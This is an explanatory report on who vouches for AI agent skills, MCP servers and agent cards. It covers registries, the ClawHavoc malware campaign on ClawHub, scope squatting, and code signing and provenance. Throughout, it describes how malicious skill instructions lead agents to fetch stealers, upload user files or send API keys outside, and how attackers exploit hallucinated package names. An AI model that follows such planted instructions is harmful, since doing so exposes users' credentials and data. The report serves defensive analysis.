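# Who Vouches for AI Agents and Tools in Open Ecosystems

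## What it means to vouch for an AI agent or tool

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools on someone's behalf. It may answer mail, edit files, run commands or place orders. Much of what it can do comes from components, which are parts that strangers wrote and put online. To vouch for a component is to make a claim about it that someone else will act on, such as that a known company wrote it or that it contains no malware.

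Skills and MCP servers are the components with large public catalogues. A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions, SKILL.md, and often scripts. An agent loads the text and follows it. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for these connections. It runs on the user's computer or a remote machine. Model files are also components, and so is another company's agent when one's own agent interacts with it.

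A component's publisher is the person or organisation that puts it online. A registry is a public list that maps a component's name to its publisher, versions and location. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2025) opened a preview of an official registry for MCP servers that September. A marketplace is a registry that also ranks, hosts or sells components. Examples include ClawHub, which serves users of the open-source agent OpenClaw, and skills.sh, which ranks components by install count, according to Vercel's *About skills.sh*. The relying party is the user, company or other agent that acts on a claim about a component.

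### From upload to action

To publish a skill that does arithmetic, for example, its author writes a SKILL.md file, adds a script, signs in to ClawHub and uploads the folder. ClawHub then shows a page for the skill with its description, version history, download count, stars and security scan results.

When a user later gives an agent a task that needs arithmetic, the agent may search a catalogue for help. In *SkillSeek* (2026), a research system for such searches, one tool returns the names and short descriptions of the best matches, and another loads the full SKILL.md for the one the agent picks. The agent therefore chooses based on a line or two that the publisher wrote.

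The next steps are less like ordinary installation. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trace them in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. SKILL.md contains a command with a blank in it, such as `python3 scripts/calc.py eval "<expression>"`. The agent fills the blank from the user's request, or from a web page or email it has just read. The host program runs the finished command on the user's machine with the user's privileges, then adds the output to the text the agent uses to decide its next step.

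### Five claims that come apart

Someone who vouches for that skill may be claiming any of five things:

- who published it;
- that nobody has changed it since;
- what it does when it runs;
- how it served the people who used it before;
- who will pay if it does harm.

People who see one badge tend to assume all five, but one can be true without another. Suppose a bookkeeping firm, Larkfield, publishes a skill called invoice-filer, and the marketplace confirms that the account belongs to Larkfield. Another site mirrors the catalogue and offers a copy with one line added. Larkfield did publish invoice-filer, but users of the mirror are running a version that Larkfield never released.

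The copy could match Larkfield's release byte for byte and still have a false description. For example, the description might promise that invoices stay on the user's computer, while the final step in SKILL.md directs the agent to upload each one to an outside address for "validation". *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (Yang, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar trick, with a CSV file instead of invoices, as its example of a malicious skill that needs no code.

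Suppose instead that invoice-filer does exactly what its description promises, but Larkfield's own staff opened most of the accounts behind the 4,000 glowing ratings on its page. The ratings then misrepresent the tool's record with other users, even though the description of its behaviour is true.

Finally, suppose all 4,000 customers are real and satisfied. Larkfield has promised to compensate anyone the skill harms, but it has no insurance and almost no money, so the customer bears the loss when an agent using invoice-filer pays a forged bill. Conversely, a rich marketplace could refund the victims of a publisher nobody can identify.

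### What sets these components apart from ordinary software

Buyers of ordinary software need answers to the same five questions, but with agents the answers are harder to get and go out of date sooner, partly because of the text itself.

The instructions in a skill are written in prose but function as code. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes a skill called "Yahoo Finance" that no antivirus engine flagged because its archive held almost no code. The harm came from a setup instruction to download and run a program. "The malware is the workflow," VirusTotal wrote. When OpenClaw announced virus scanning for ClawHub, it acknowledged that a skill that uses natural language to misdirect an agent "won't trigger a virus signature". *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills, which can be only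 partly verified in advance, with plain software tools, whose inputs and outputs follow a schema that a reviewer can check before use.

A skill also normally acts with whatever authority the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined 6,309 listings from ClawHub and SkillsMP, another skill marketplace. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands, and 13% that they could reach credentials. A skill's author may list tools in the header of SKILL.md. This removes confirmation prompts for those tools but leaves the others available, even though the list looks like a permission system. Only 770 of the 6,061 listings with a readable header declared anything, and 59% of those understated what the skill could do.

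Some software had broad authority before agent skills existed. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript code, also run without a sandbox, while browser extensions run inside one. The larger change is in who decides to use the software. A developer who adopts an npm package writes the calls to it and can review them, whereas an agent may find a skill, choose it and compose the call without human review. Even when a user does approve a skill, that one approval covers later file access, downloads and network connections the user never considered, which the paper calls a "consent gap".

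Remote components raise a further difficulty because the user holds no copy. The operator of a remote MCP server can replace its tools overnight and keep the same name and address. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that none of the 72,606 version records in the official MCP Registry contained a definition of the server's tools, because the format has no place for one. The registry therefore can't show whether a server's tools have changed. A skill on the user's disk can have the same weakness. Unit 42, the threat research team of Palo Alto Networks, found a financial-advice skill that fetched its product list from the publisher's site each time it ran, so the publisher could change what the agent recommended after someone had inspected the skill.

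### ClawHavoc

The first large test of an open skill marketplace came within weeks of OpenClaw becoming popular in early 2026. OpenClaw, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, runs on the user's own machine and can execute commands there. The only restriction on publishing a skill on ClawHub was that the publisher needed a GitHub account at least one week old, according to Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc*, an analysis by a Chinese security company's response team.

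The first malicious skill appeared on 27 January. On 31 January seven uploaders added 386 more, 354 of them from one account, hightower6eu. The next day the security company Koi (2026) disclosed the attack. It had audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and counted 341 as malicious, of which 335 seemed to belong to one campaign that it named ClawHavoc.

The skills had plausible names, such as solana-wallet-tracker and youtube-summarize-pro, and professional-looking documentation. The documentation included an instruction, under the heading "Prerequisites", to install a helper program before first use. Windows users got a password-protected archive that contained a keystroke-logging trojan and that antivirus scanners could not open. Mac users got a command to paste into the terminal, which fetched Atomic Stealer, a program that criminals can buy for $500 to $1,000 a month.

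Atomic Stealer takes saved passwords, browser data, Telegram sessions, SSH keys (which open remote servers), documents and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet. Koi compiled that list by analysing the program, not by counting confirmed thefts. In keeping with the focus on wallets, 111 of the skills posed as cryptocurrency tools. Another 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's command-line program, so users who mistyped the name might install them by mistake. One of the six malicious skills outside the main campaign posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's configuration file, where users keep keys to paid AI services, to an outside address.

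The failure involved only some of the five claims. A perfect check of origin and integrity would have passed every skill, because the account hightower6eu did publish them and nothing suggests that anyone altered them afterwards. But the account name pointed to no known person, and passing the age rule showed only that someone had waited a week. Nobody had compared what the skills did with what their pages advertised.

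OpenClaw announced on 3 February that it had removed the malicious skills from its marketplace, ClawHub, by hand, and its founder, Peter Steinberger, added a report button. Each user could have up to 20 reports open, and ClawHub would automatically hide any skill that three or more users had reported. User reporting is cheap and quick to build, but somebody has to notice the attack first. When Antiy CERT published its analysis, 60 malicious packages from one uploader were still available, with 14,285 downloads between them. ClawHub added automated scanning within days, as Underhill reported in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (2026). OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* still describes ClawHub as open to publishing, now with moderation holds, hidden listings and account bans.

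### Why the totals disagree

Published counts of malicious skills on ClawHub in those early weeks range from 49 to 1,184, partly because they were made on different dates. By 16 February, Koi had raised its count from 341 to 824. ClawHub had meanwhile grown from 2,857 skills to more than 10,700, so the share Koi counted as malicious fell from about 12% to under 8%.

Antiy CERT had already counted 1,184 malicious packages by 5 February because it included every one that had ever appeared, even those already gone. Two accounts had uploaded 1,067 of them. The still higher share that Unit 42 repeats, about 17%, comes from the security company Bitdefender and refers to the skills it analysed in the first few weeks.

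Definitions matter at least as much. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, found 49 that were likely malicious, a seventh of Koi's first count in a catalogue of nearly the same size. Different snapshot dates, different counting rules and missed detections could each explain some of the gap. Liu and colleagues found a "vulnerability" in 26.1% of 31,132 skills from two other marketplaces, but their term covers deliberate attacks, careless code and patterns that are merely risky. Patterns that strongly suggested malice appeared in 5.2% of the skills.

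Yang and colleagues manually rechecked 157 skills that an earlier study had confirmed as malicious, and kept 95. In another collection, they reduced 703 supposedly malicious samples to 193 by removing duplicates, and confirmed 148 of those as malicious. If an attacker uploads the same skill fifty times, the uploads can be counted as one attack or fifty. Counting duplicates once gives better evidence of how many distinct attacks exist, while counting every upload gives better evidence of how often a person browsing the catalogue might have run into one.

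### How large the ecosystem is

ClawHub has kept growing since. The skill counts in the table come from Li and colleagues and from Yang and colleagues. The figure for the official MCP Registry comes from *Same Name, Different Server*, and those for the other server directories come from *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026).

| Catalogue | Contents | Date |
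|---|---|---|
| ClawHub | 48,682 skills from 17,130 authors | March 2026 |
| ClawHub | 85,130 skills in a crawl | published November 2026 |
| SkillsMP | over 4 million skill files | published November 2026 |
| Official MCP Registry | 21,643 servers | August 2026 |
| Glama | 61,213 servers | published October 2026 |
| MCP World | 45,340 servers | published October 2026 |
| MCP Market | 30,136 servers | published October 2026 |
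| MCP.so | 17,858 servers | published October 2026 |

Adding these totals together could count the same server more than once, since it can appear in several directories. SkillsMP, which had 15,082 files in December 2025, gathers them from public code repositories, which helps explain why its total is so far above ClawHub's. Many entries also don't work. For *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) tried to connect to a random sample of 400 servers of the kind that users run locally. Of these, 48.8% completed the opening exchange of messages, and 37.5% never started.

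The number of places to look is a problem for a relying party. *Ads for Agents* (2026) reports a search that found 155 candidate directories of MCP servers. Use is more concentrated than supply. *After the Party* (2026) reports that the top tenth of ClawHub's skills received 46.93% of all downloads. Carefully checking that tenth would cover nearly half of downloads, but the rest are spread over tens of thousands of skills that few people have ever looked at.

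### The market for lemons

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof took used cars as his example of what happens when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. Suppose a careful skill costs $10 to build and is worth $12 to a user, a careless one costs $2 and is worth $3, and the market holds equal numbers of each. A user who cannot tell them apart will pay at most the average value, $7.50. Careful publishers cannot cover their costs at that price, so they leave. Users then work out that only careless skills remain, and offer $3. Trades in careful skills, which would have benefited both sides, no longer happen. Users of real skills seem to face the same lack of information, since Pandey and colleagues found that almost none of what a skill can reach is visible at installation. Akerlof's model applies less well to free skills, because a hobbyist may go on doing careful work for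 nothing, but a company that pays for a security review still gains little if users cannot distinguish its skill from a rival's. Akerlof's remedies were guarantees, brand names and licences, which vouch for what the buyer cannot see. They help only when a bad seller cannot get the same mark as easily as a good one, and hightower6eu could get a week-old GitHub account as easily as anyone else.

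## Registries and names: what a listing proves

The official MCP Registry does better than ClawHub's age rule. It reserves part of each name, the namespace, for one publisher and makes that publisher prove a right to it.

### Publishing on the official MCP Registry

Suppose that Larkfield, the bookkeeping firm, also writes an MCP server called ledger-lookup, which lets a customer's agent read the customer's accounts. The registry stores no code, only a short record called server.json that points to code or to a running server elsewhere. Larkfield therefore puts its program on npm first, as the Model Context Protocol's publishing tutorial instructs. It then writes a record like this one and submits it with a command-line tool:

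```json
{
  "name": "com.larkfield/ledger-lookup",
  "title": "Larkfield Ledger Lookup",
  "description": "Read balances and invoices from your account",
  "version": "1.0.0",
  "packages": [
    {
      "registryType": "npm",
      "identifier": "@larkfield/ledger-lookup",
      "version": "1.0.0",
      "transport": { "type": "stdio" }
    }
  ]
}
```

The name starts with Larkfield's web domain written in reverse, and the registry requires proof that Larkfield controls larkfield.com. The Model Context Protocol's authentication guide gives two ways to prove this, both using a pair of cryptographic keys. Larkfield keeps the private key and publishes the public key, either in a DNS TXT record (a line of text attached to the domain in the internet's address system) or in a file at a fixed place on its website. At login, the publishing tool signs a timestamp with the private key. The registry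 then fetches the public key from the domain and uses it to check the signature.

A publisher with no domain can log in through GitHub and use names that begin with `io.github.` followed by their username. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name. Previously, any member could publish servers under that name or overwrite existing ones.

Either proof shows who had control at login. The registry tries every key it finds on a domain, so a former employee who kept an old private key could continue publishing as Larkfield until someone deleted the matching record. If larkfield.com expired, its next buyer could also pass the same test.

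The registry then checks the package itself, to stop people from listing a popular npm package under their own name and posing as its author. An npm package must contain an `mcpName` field that matches the name in the record. Larkfield's record points to the package, and only someone able to publish that package could have put Larkfield's name in it. Other package types get different checks, some much weaker, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* and its guide to remote servers.

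| What the record points to | What the registry looks for |
|---|---|
| npm package | An `mcpName` field that matches the record |
| PyPI or NuGet package | The server's name in the README, which may be in a hidden comment |
| Cargo package | The server's name in the visible README text |
| Docker image | A matching label inside the image |
| MCPB bundle (a ready-to-run file on GitHub or GitLab) | The letters "mcp" in the file's web address |
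| Remote server | No proof that the publisher controls the address |

The MCPB check provides no evidence of ownership. The record for a bundle must also include a hash, a short fingerprint of the file, but the registry doesn't compare the hash with the file and leaves that to the program that installs the bundle.

Once the registry accepts a version, that version's record is fixed except for a status field, which can change from active to deprecated or deleted. A record marked "deleted" normally stays readable, and the operators of other catalogues that copied it decide whether to drop it. Larkfield can't remove its own server, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions*, although it can publish a new version.

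The registry was still a preview on 30 November 2026, almost fifteen months after it opened, and its operators warned in the documentation that they might reset its data. The Model Context Protocol's April 2026 charter for the group that runs the registry set no target date for general availability.

### What the registry leaves to others

None of these steps involves reading the server's code, running it or judging its quality. The Model Context Protocol's registry overview leaves security scanning to upstream package registries, such as npm and PyPI, and to downstream marketplaces. The registry's moderation policy tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't function, but they keep servers with bugs or known security vulnerabilities.

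Many servers in Afsar's sample never started. This fits that warning, since the policy would allow truly broken servers to be removed. Some may have failed only because the test lacked an account or setting they needed.

The operators give two reasons for this restraint. The first is limited capacity. The registry is a community project with more than 20,000 servers in its catalogue, and its charter lists four current members. The second is that the operators want the registry to supply many catalogues with different standards, so they put ranking outside the group's remit and ask host applications not to read the registry directly. A company could use the registry's records to build an internal catalogue of only the servers its own staff have reviewed, while a hobbyist directory could use the same records and list everything.

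This division of labour works best for packages. A remote server has no package, so npm and PyPI have nothing to scan. A marketplace can connect to the server and inspect its responses, but it usually can't see the code behind them. An application that reads the official registry directly, against the advice, gets no downstream review.

Marketplaces that pass the records on can add their own findings. The Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* gives an example in which a marketplace adds a user rating and a scan result showing no vulnerabilities, under a key that contains the marketplace's domain. Publishers can also attach up to 4 KB of their own data, which the registry files under a key that begins with `io.modelcontextprotocol.registry` and ends with `publisher-provided`. A dishonest publisher could write "no vulnerabilities found" there, and a program that checks only the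 start of the key might mistake this for the registry's own finding.

### A verified name that misleads

Suppose Larkfield offers ledger-lookup as a remote server instead of an npm package. The company proves control of larkfield.com and publishes the record as com.larkfield/ledger-lookup. A contractor runs the service, so the address in the record is on the contractor's domain, brightstack.net. The registry accepts this because it checks the domain in the name, not the one in the address.

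Two years later the contractor goes out of business and brightstack.net expires. A stranger buys the domain and sets up a server with the same tools at the old address. Customers' agents connect as before, and the new server keeps a copy of every login.

Everything the registry verified is still true: Larkfield owns larkfield.com, it published the record, and nobody has altered it. But customers are now handing their account details to a thief. The two domains have differed since the first day, when the arrangement was honest, so the mismatch would not have shown a user that anything had changed. Larkfield can publish a new version with a safe address, but that doesn't help a customer whose program keeps using the old one.

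The Model Context Protocol's guide suggests that publishers base a server's name on the domain that hosts it, so that users can see the two belong together. That would have helped here, but it is only a suggestion, and a registry that enforced it would turn away publishers who rent hosting under someone else's domain.

### Borrowed names on ClawHub

ClawHub requires less proof of identity but checks more of the content. Its age rule was still in force in May 2026, according to its documentation. Because ClawHub stores the files themselves, it can examine exactly what a user will install. It now hides each new release until automated security checks pass, according to OpenClaw's *Publishing*.

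ClawHub also distributes plugins, packages that extend the agent program and often contain code. Many have names of the form @owner/package, and npm users have learned to read the first part, called the scope, as the publisher. By 11 June 2026, OpenClaw's documentation required the scope to match the account that publishes the plugin.

Six days later, the company Manifold Security reported 23 plugins that broke the rule. All 23 ran code and had names beginning with @openclaw or @clawhub, but belonged to accounts with no connection to either (Underhill, 2026, *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks*). One was called @openclaw/security-gate. The 23 made up 1.5% of the catalogue's 1,508 plugins and 4.1% of the 557 that had a scope. Both figures count misuse of only these two names, so they exclude any plugin that borrowed another company's name.

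Manifold reviewed all the plugins by hand and found no malicious code. VPN Central's *23 ClawHub Plugins Used Official-Looking Scopes to Impersonate Trusted OpenClaw Tools* reports that ClawHub's scanner had marked six as suspicious and 17 as clean. Some plugin authors may simply have thought that "@openclaw" meant "for OpenClaw". But anyone who installed security-gate because of its prefix had trusted a stranger, who could later make the plugin dangerous through an update.

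So ClawHub had the rule but failed to enforce it. Help Net Security's *23 ClawHub plugins squatting official scopes expose AI registry security gaps* adds that the official scopes were not reserved for every package already published, which suggests that ClawHub checked newer plugins in a way it had not checked older ones.

ClawHub hid the 23 plugins by 19 June and added a procedure for disputes. Under OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims*, a company can file a public claim if someone else holds its name. It can support the claim with evidence such as its GitHub history, proof that it owns a domain, or control of the same name on npm. Staff may then transfer the name, hide the listing, ask for more proof, or reject the claim.

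ClawHub's complaint procedure gives rightful owners a remedy, but they have to notice the problem first. The MCP Registry requires publishers to prove they control a domain before publishing under its name, whereas ClawHub considers such proof when somebody complains. This is easier on hobbyists, who may have no domain, and harder on companies that have never heard of ClawHub.

### Look-alike and invented names

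Proof of domain control stops a stranger from publishing as com.larkfield, but the stranger can still buy larkfield-ledger.com and publish, with equally valid proof, as com.larkfield-ledger. The title in the record is free text, and the documented checks cover only its length and format. An application that displays titles could therefore show both publishers' listings as "Larkfield Ledger Lookup".

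The impostor could even give Larkfield's own server as the address, because the registry allows several names to point to one server. The tool would then work in any trial, and the impostor could change the address in a later version. When the registry opened, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers said they could remove a server that impersonates a legitimate service after the community flags the server.

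Look-alikes of ClawHub's command-line program made up 8.5% of the malicious skills in Koi's first count. Many others imitated a type of product instead of a particular publisher. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) describes fake cryptocurrency trading systems and social media tools. Namespace checks offer little protection against these imitations because no company owns a general product category, such as wallet trackers.

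Language models are another source of wrong names. A model asked to install a tool may produce a plausible name that nobody has registered. An attacker who learns which names models tend to invent can register them and wait for a model to use one.

Namespaces limit the damage when a model invents only the part of a name after the slash. If it makes up com.larkfield/tax-filer, only Larkfield can publish under that name, and until it does, the installation fails harmlessly. If the model makes up a whole domain or GitHub username, the first person to register it will pass every check the registry makes. npm also accepts names without a namespace, and an invented one goes to whoever claims it first.

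### Finding components across registries

An agent that needs a service may have to look beyond any one registry. The Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that lets agents built by different companies work together, relies on agent cards. An agent card is a file that serves as an agent's listing. The agent's operator writes it, giving the agent's name, address and capabilities, and registries don't necessarily check it. A card on larkfield.com is evidence that whoever controls that domain put it there, but only Larkfield vouches for the agent's competence at bookkeeping. Operators can also sign their cards, which helps show where a copied card came from.

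*ARD Specification* (Bu, Guha and Smith, 2026) describes Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a way to search for agents, skills and MCP servers across many catalogues. Version 0.91, dated 26 August, is still a proposal. Most models now choose tools by reading every available description, which becomes impractical with thousands of tools. Under ARD, the agent would send a query to a separate search service, which could also use information about who published a tool and how people use it.

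ARD ties each entry to a domain. According to API Evangelist, a publisher places a catalogue file at a fixed address on its own site, or adds a DNS record that points to one. Each entry has an identifier that contains the domain, so Larkfield's might be `urn:air:larkfield.com:finance:ledger-lookup`. No central body has to grant the name, and none can mark a harmful entry as deleted for everyone, so each search service would have to decide for itself whether to drop it.

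The tie is only as secure as the website, because an intruder who can edit files on larkfield.com can add an entry that looks as genuine as the rest. A publisher may sign its catalogue, but according to specification.website's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)*, checking the signature is circular if anyone who can alter the catalogue can also alter the page that holds the keys.

Other proposals, such as DNS-AID, would put records for individual agents in the DNS itself. An intruder would then need access to the domain's DNS settings, which a company may manage separately from its website. But a small firm may own a domain and have nobody who knows how to edit those records. A person whose only online identity is an email address usually has no domain, because the one in the address belongs to the email provider. Some other party has to confirm which agent belongs to that person, which in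 effect makes it a registry.

### Who governs the names

The formats behind these listings increasingly belong to one body. On 9 December 2025, the Linux Foundation, which hosts many open-source projects, announced the Agentic AI Foundation, and Anthropic gave the new foundation the Model Context Protocol (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). The founding "platinum" members were AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and platinum membership cost $350,000 (Willison, 2025). By October 2026 the foundation had ten projects, including Agent2Agent (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

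One of the newest was Agent Skills, the standard that defines the format of a skill. In *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (22 October 2026), Anthropic handed over the standard's name, logo, GitHub organisation and web domain. More than 70 agent platforms had adopted the standard by then, and Anthropic reported 1 million published skills and nearly 280 million installations. Engineers from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other companies maintain the standard as individuals, and nobody has to join the foundation to use the standard or contribute to it.

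Since the transfer, Anthropic no longer owns the standard's name or website, so a rival can adopt the format with less fear that Anthropic will later change the terms. However, the foundation does not control every related project. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) explained in August that Agent Plugins, a format for bundling skills and MCP servers, is independently governed and had not applied to join. ARD is not among the ten projects either.

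Neutral ownership of a format doesn't determine who may use a particular name or whether the component behind it is safe. Anthropic's donation didn't include a catalogue of skills. OpenClaw still sets the rules on ClawHub, and the MCP Registry relies on outsiders for its namespaces. Domain registrars determine who holds larkfield.com, and Microsoft-owned GitHub determines who holds a username. If two firms called Larkfield want the name, the MCP Registry gives com.larkfield to the one that holds larkfield.com, but OpenClaw's staff could weigh the evidence and give @larkfield on ClawHub to the other.

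## Code signing and build records

Controlling a name doesn't stop others from altering the files distributed under it. In the earlier example, a mirror site offered a copy of Larkfield's invoice-filer with one line added. Code signing lets a user detect that change no matter where the copy came from.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash is a file's fingerprint, and the common SHA-256 method produces one 64 characters long whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, but adding one line to SKILL.md gives a completely different one. If Larkfield publishes the hash on its website, a user can compute the hash of a downloaded copy and compare the two.

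An intruder who can replace the file may also be able to replace the printed hash, but a digital signature is harder to forge. To sign the file, Larkfield needs a key pair like the one it uses to log in to the MCP Registry. Its signing program uses the private key and the file's hash to make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file. The mirror doesn't have the private key, so it can't make a valid Larkfield signature for its altered copy.

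A hash check matches only exact bytes. Fixing a typo changes the hash as much as a malicious edit does, and an attacker who rewords a malicious skill gets a new hash that no blocklist contains. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes a fingerprint for skills that stays similar when someone paraphrases a prompt or renames a function. This fingerprint might help marketplaces find reworded copies, but its scoring is a prototype.

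### Tying a key to a person

A signature shows that the holder of some private key signed the file. The user still has to know whose key it is.

The older approach relies on a certificate authority, a company that operating systems trust to check identities. It issues a certificate, a signed statement that a public key belongs to Larkfield. According to *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* (2025), code signing began with operating-system makers who wanted to stop untrusted programs from running. These certificates usually last a year or more, and Larkfield has to guard the private key all that time. A thief who copies the key can sign as Larkfield until the authority cancels the certificate.

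AISLE's *The Notepad++ Supply Chain Breach* explains that from July 2025, Notepad++, a popular Windows text editor, used a certificate it had issued to itself. The private key was in the project's public GitHub repository, so anyone could have signed as Notepad++ without stealing a key. The editor's updater also failed to check downloads properly, so attackers who had broken into the project's web host could send chosen organisations a different file. The project later went back to a commercial certificate and fixed the check.

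Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids long-lived keys. Suppose a developer at Larkfield uses it to sign invoice-filer:

1. **Login.** The signing tool creates a new pair of keys and asks the developer to log in with an existing account, such as one at GitHub or Google. The login provider returns a token, a signed statement of who logged in.
2. **Certificate.** The tool sends the token and the public key to Fulcio, Sigstore's certificate authority. Fulcio checks the token and issues a certificate that ties the key to the account for about ten minutes.
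3. **Signature.** The tool signs the file's hash and throws the private key away.
4. **Public log.** The tool records the signature and certificate in Rekor, a public log that accepts additions but no deletions.
5. **Check.** The user's program confirms that Fulcio issued the certificate, that the signature fits the file, that the signing happened before the certificate expired, and that the account is the one the user expected.

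Larkfield can also use the log to watch for signatures in its name that it never made. A program that doesn't compare the signing account with the expected one will accept a valid signature from anyone, and this check is easy to leave out. *Identity-Based Signing Shifts, Not Solves, Usability* (2026) examined five systems of this type and concluded that they move the difficulties of signing elsewhere instead of removing them.

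A Sigstore signature does not record which registry delivered a file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) notes that a file uploaded to two registries has the same signature on both. This is convenient for honest mirrors, but a company that wants its agents to install only from an internal registry needs some other check.

### Recording how a file was built

The file a user installs often differs from the source code that reviewers read, because a build process has compiled or bundled it. Malicious code can enter during that step. A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source code and build process that produced a file. When an automated build service makes the file, the build can authenticate to Sigstore, and the certificate contains the project's repository and workflow (the script that runs the build) instead of a person's account.

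SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open framework for grading build records. Build Level 1 requires a record to exist. At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and authenticates the record. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from one another and prevents them from accessing the signing keys. SLSA (2026) rates npm's built-in provenance at Level 2.

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious files across 42 packages of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. All the files had valid attestations with the correct repository and workflow. The attackers had proposed a code change, which ran automatically and left malicious code in a cache that several builds shared. The genuine release build loaded that code, which took the build's login token and used it to publish the files.

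The SLSA project argues that a Level 3 service would have blocked this route, since one build could not have altered another's cache. That seems right, but Level 3 does not prohibit the project setting that let a stranger's code run. It also can't detect malicious code that a maintainer has approved, because the record of that build would be accurate. Checking for the expected workflow would not have helped TanStack's users either. One available clue was that packages had appeared during both release runs even though the runs failed.

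### Trusted publishing

Registries can use the same kind of login to decide who may publish. Under trusted publishing, Larkfield tells npm or PyPI which repository and workflow may release ledger-lookup. The workflow proves its identity with a short-lived token each time it publishes, so Larkfield doesn't have to store a long-lived publishing token that someone could steal. PyPI introduced the method in April 2023 and npm in July 2025, according to GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain*. On npm, trusted publishing also creates provenance automatically, as GitHub announced in 2025.

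Trusted publishing restricts releases to the named workflow only if the maintainers disable the other ways to publish. The OpenJS Foundation warned that npm packages could still accept releases made with ordinary tokens, and that an intruder who took over a maintainer's account could switch trusted publishing off. It judged the method not yet ready for critical projects. npm has since removed some of the obstacles. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that a package can have separate workflows for stable and test releases. Some maintainers had kept a long-lived token for this purpose. Maintainers can also hold a release until someone approves it, and npm now allows approval only after a malware scan finishes.

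### Who signs and who checks

PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used trusted publishing and that 17% of uploads over the year included an attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed npm, PyPI, crates.io (for Rust) and RubyGems, and found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of all packages, depending on the registry, had an attestation on their latest release.

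Signed provenance is more common among active projects. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, found it on 51.4% of popular npm packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. Both samples included only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, so they leave out the many abandoned packages.

There are fewer figures on how often people check these records. According to the blog Adventures in Nodeland, npm shows a tick on its website and verifies the records when a user runs `npm audit signatures`. pnpm, another program that installs npm packages, has an optional setting that blocks a release if its evidence is weaker than that of an earlier release of the same package. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public GitHub repositories with this setting turned on. That count excludes private projects and other tools, but it is tiny compared with npm's traffic.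 One package, semver, gets about a billion downloads a week.

Users who do check provenance will sometimes reject legitimate releases. With pnpm's setting on, 16 of the 1,000 most popular packages would not install, 14 of them because of semver 6.3.1, a security fix that a maintainer had published by hand. The setting flagged malicious releases in 5 of 12 reconstructed attacks that used stolen credentials. But the attackers could have got 15 of the 17 flagged releases through by adding their own provenance records, because pnpm doesn't check whose provenance it is.

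A more demanding check is to rebuild the package from its source and compare the result with the published package. Solarin and colleagues did this automatically, ignoring differences in packaging details and in files that don't run. Between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched, depending on the registry. The main obstacle was finding the exact source version. Attestations helped, although most of their apparent benefit came from the tidier practices of projects that use them.

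### Signing models, skills and agents

AI components usually consist of many files, and an attacker needs to change only one. OpenSSF Model Signing, a format from the Open Source Security Foundation, covers all the files with one signature over a list of their hashes. NVIDIA signs the models in its catalogue this way.

Signing for skills came later. In March 2026, *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed a Sigstore-like system for skills as future work. In May, NVIDIA announced that it was signing its own skills with the model-signing format and called the effort a public experiment. The signature covers every file in the skill's folder, including SKILL.md and the scripts. Users check it against a certificate that NVIDIA publishes.

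Two details weaken the scheme in practice. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* recommends a strict check, which fails if anyone has added a file. But the sample commands in the announcement include an option that ignores unsigned additions, so a user who copied those commands could approve a folder containing an extra program. Users also download the certificate from the same GitHub repository as the skills. An intruder who controlled the repository could replace both, and only users who had kept the earlier certificate would see the check fail.

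Other proposals deal with who may sign. In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026), the program that runs the agent keeps a list of trusted signers and a limit on what each may approve. It locks the list before reading any outside input, so nothing on a web page can make the agent trust a new signer. *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service* (2025) describes a directory that supports Sigstore signatures on its records of agents. The directory stores the signatures separately from the records, so an auditor can sign the same record as the publisher.

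How much a signature can cover depends on the component:

| Component | What a signature can cover | What remains outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | All the model's files | How the model behaves |
| Skill | Instructions, scripts and other files in the folder | Text the agent adds to a command; anything downloaded later |
| Local MCP server | The package and the record of its build | What the program does with a user's data |
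| Remote MCP server | The registry record and a list of tools | The code on the operator's machine |
| Agent card | The agent's name, address and stated abilities | The agent at that address |

Signing leaves a wide gap for skills because a skill's text can direct an agent to code outside the signed files. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that SKILL.md may tell the agent to run a script that downloads and runs more code. The skill's signature remains valid whatever that code contains.

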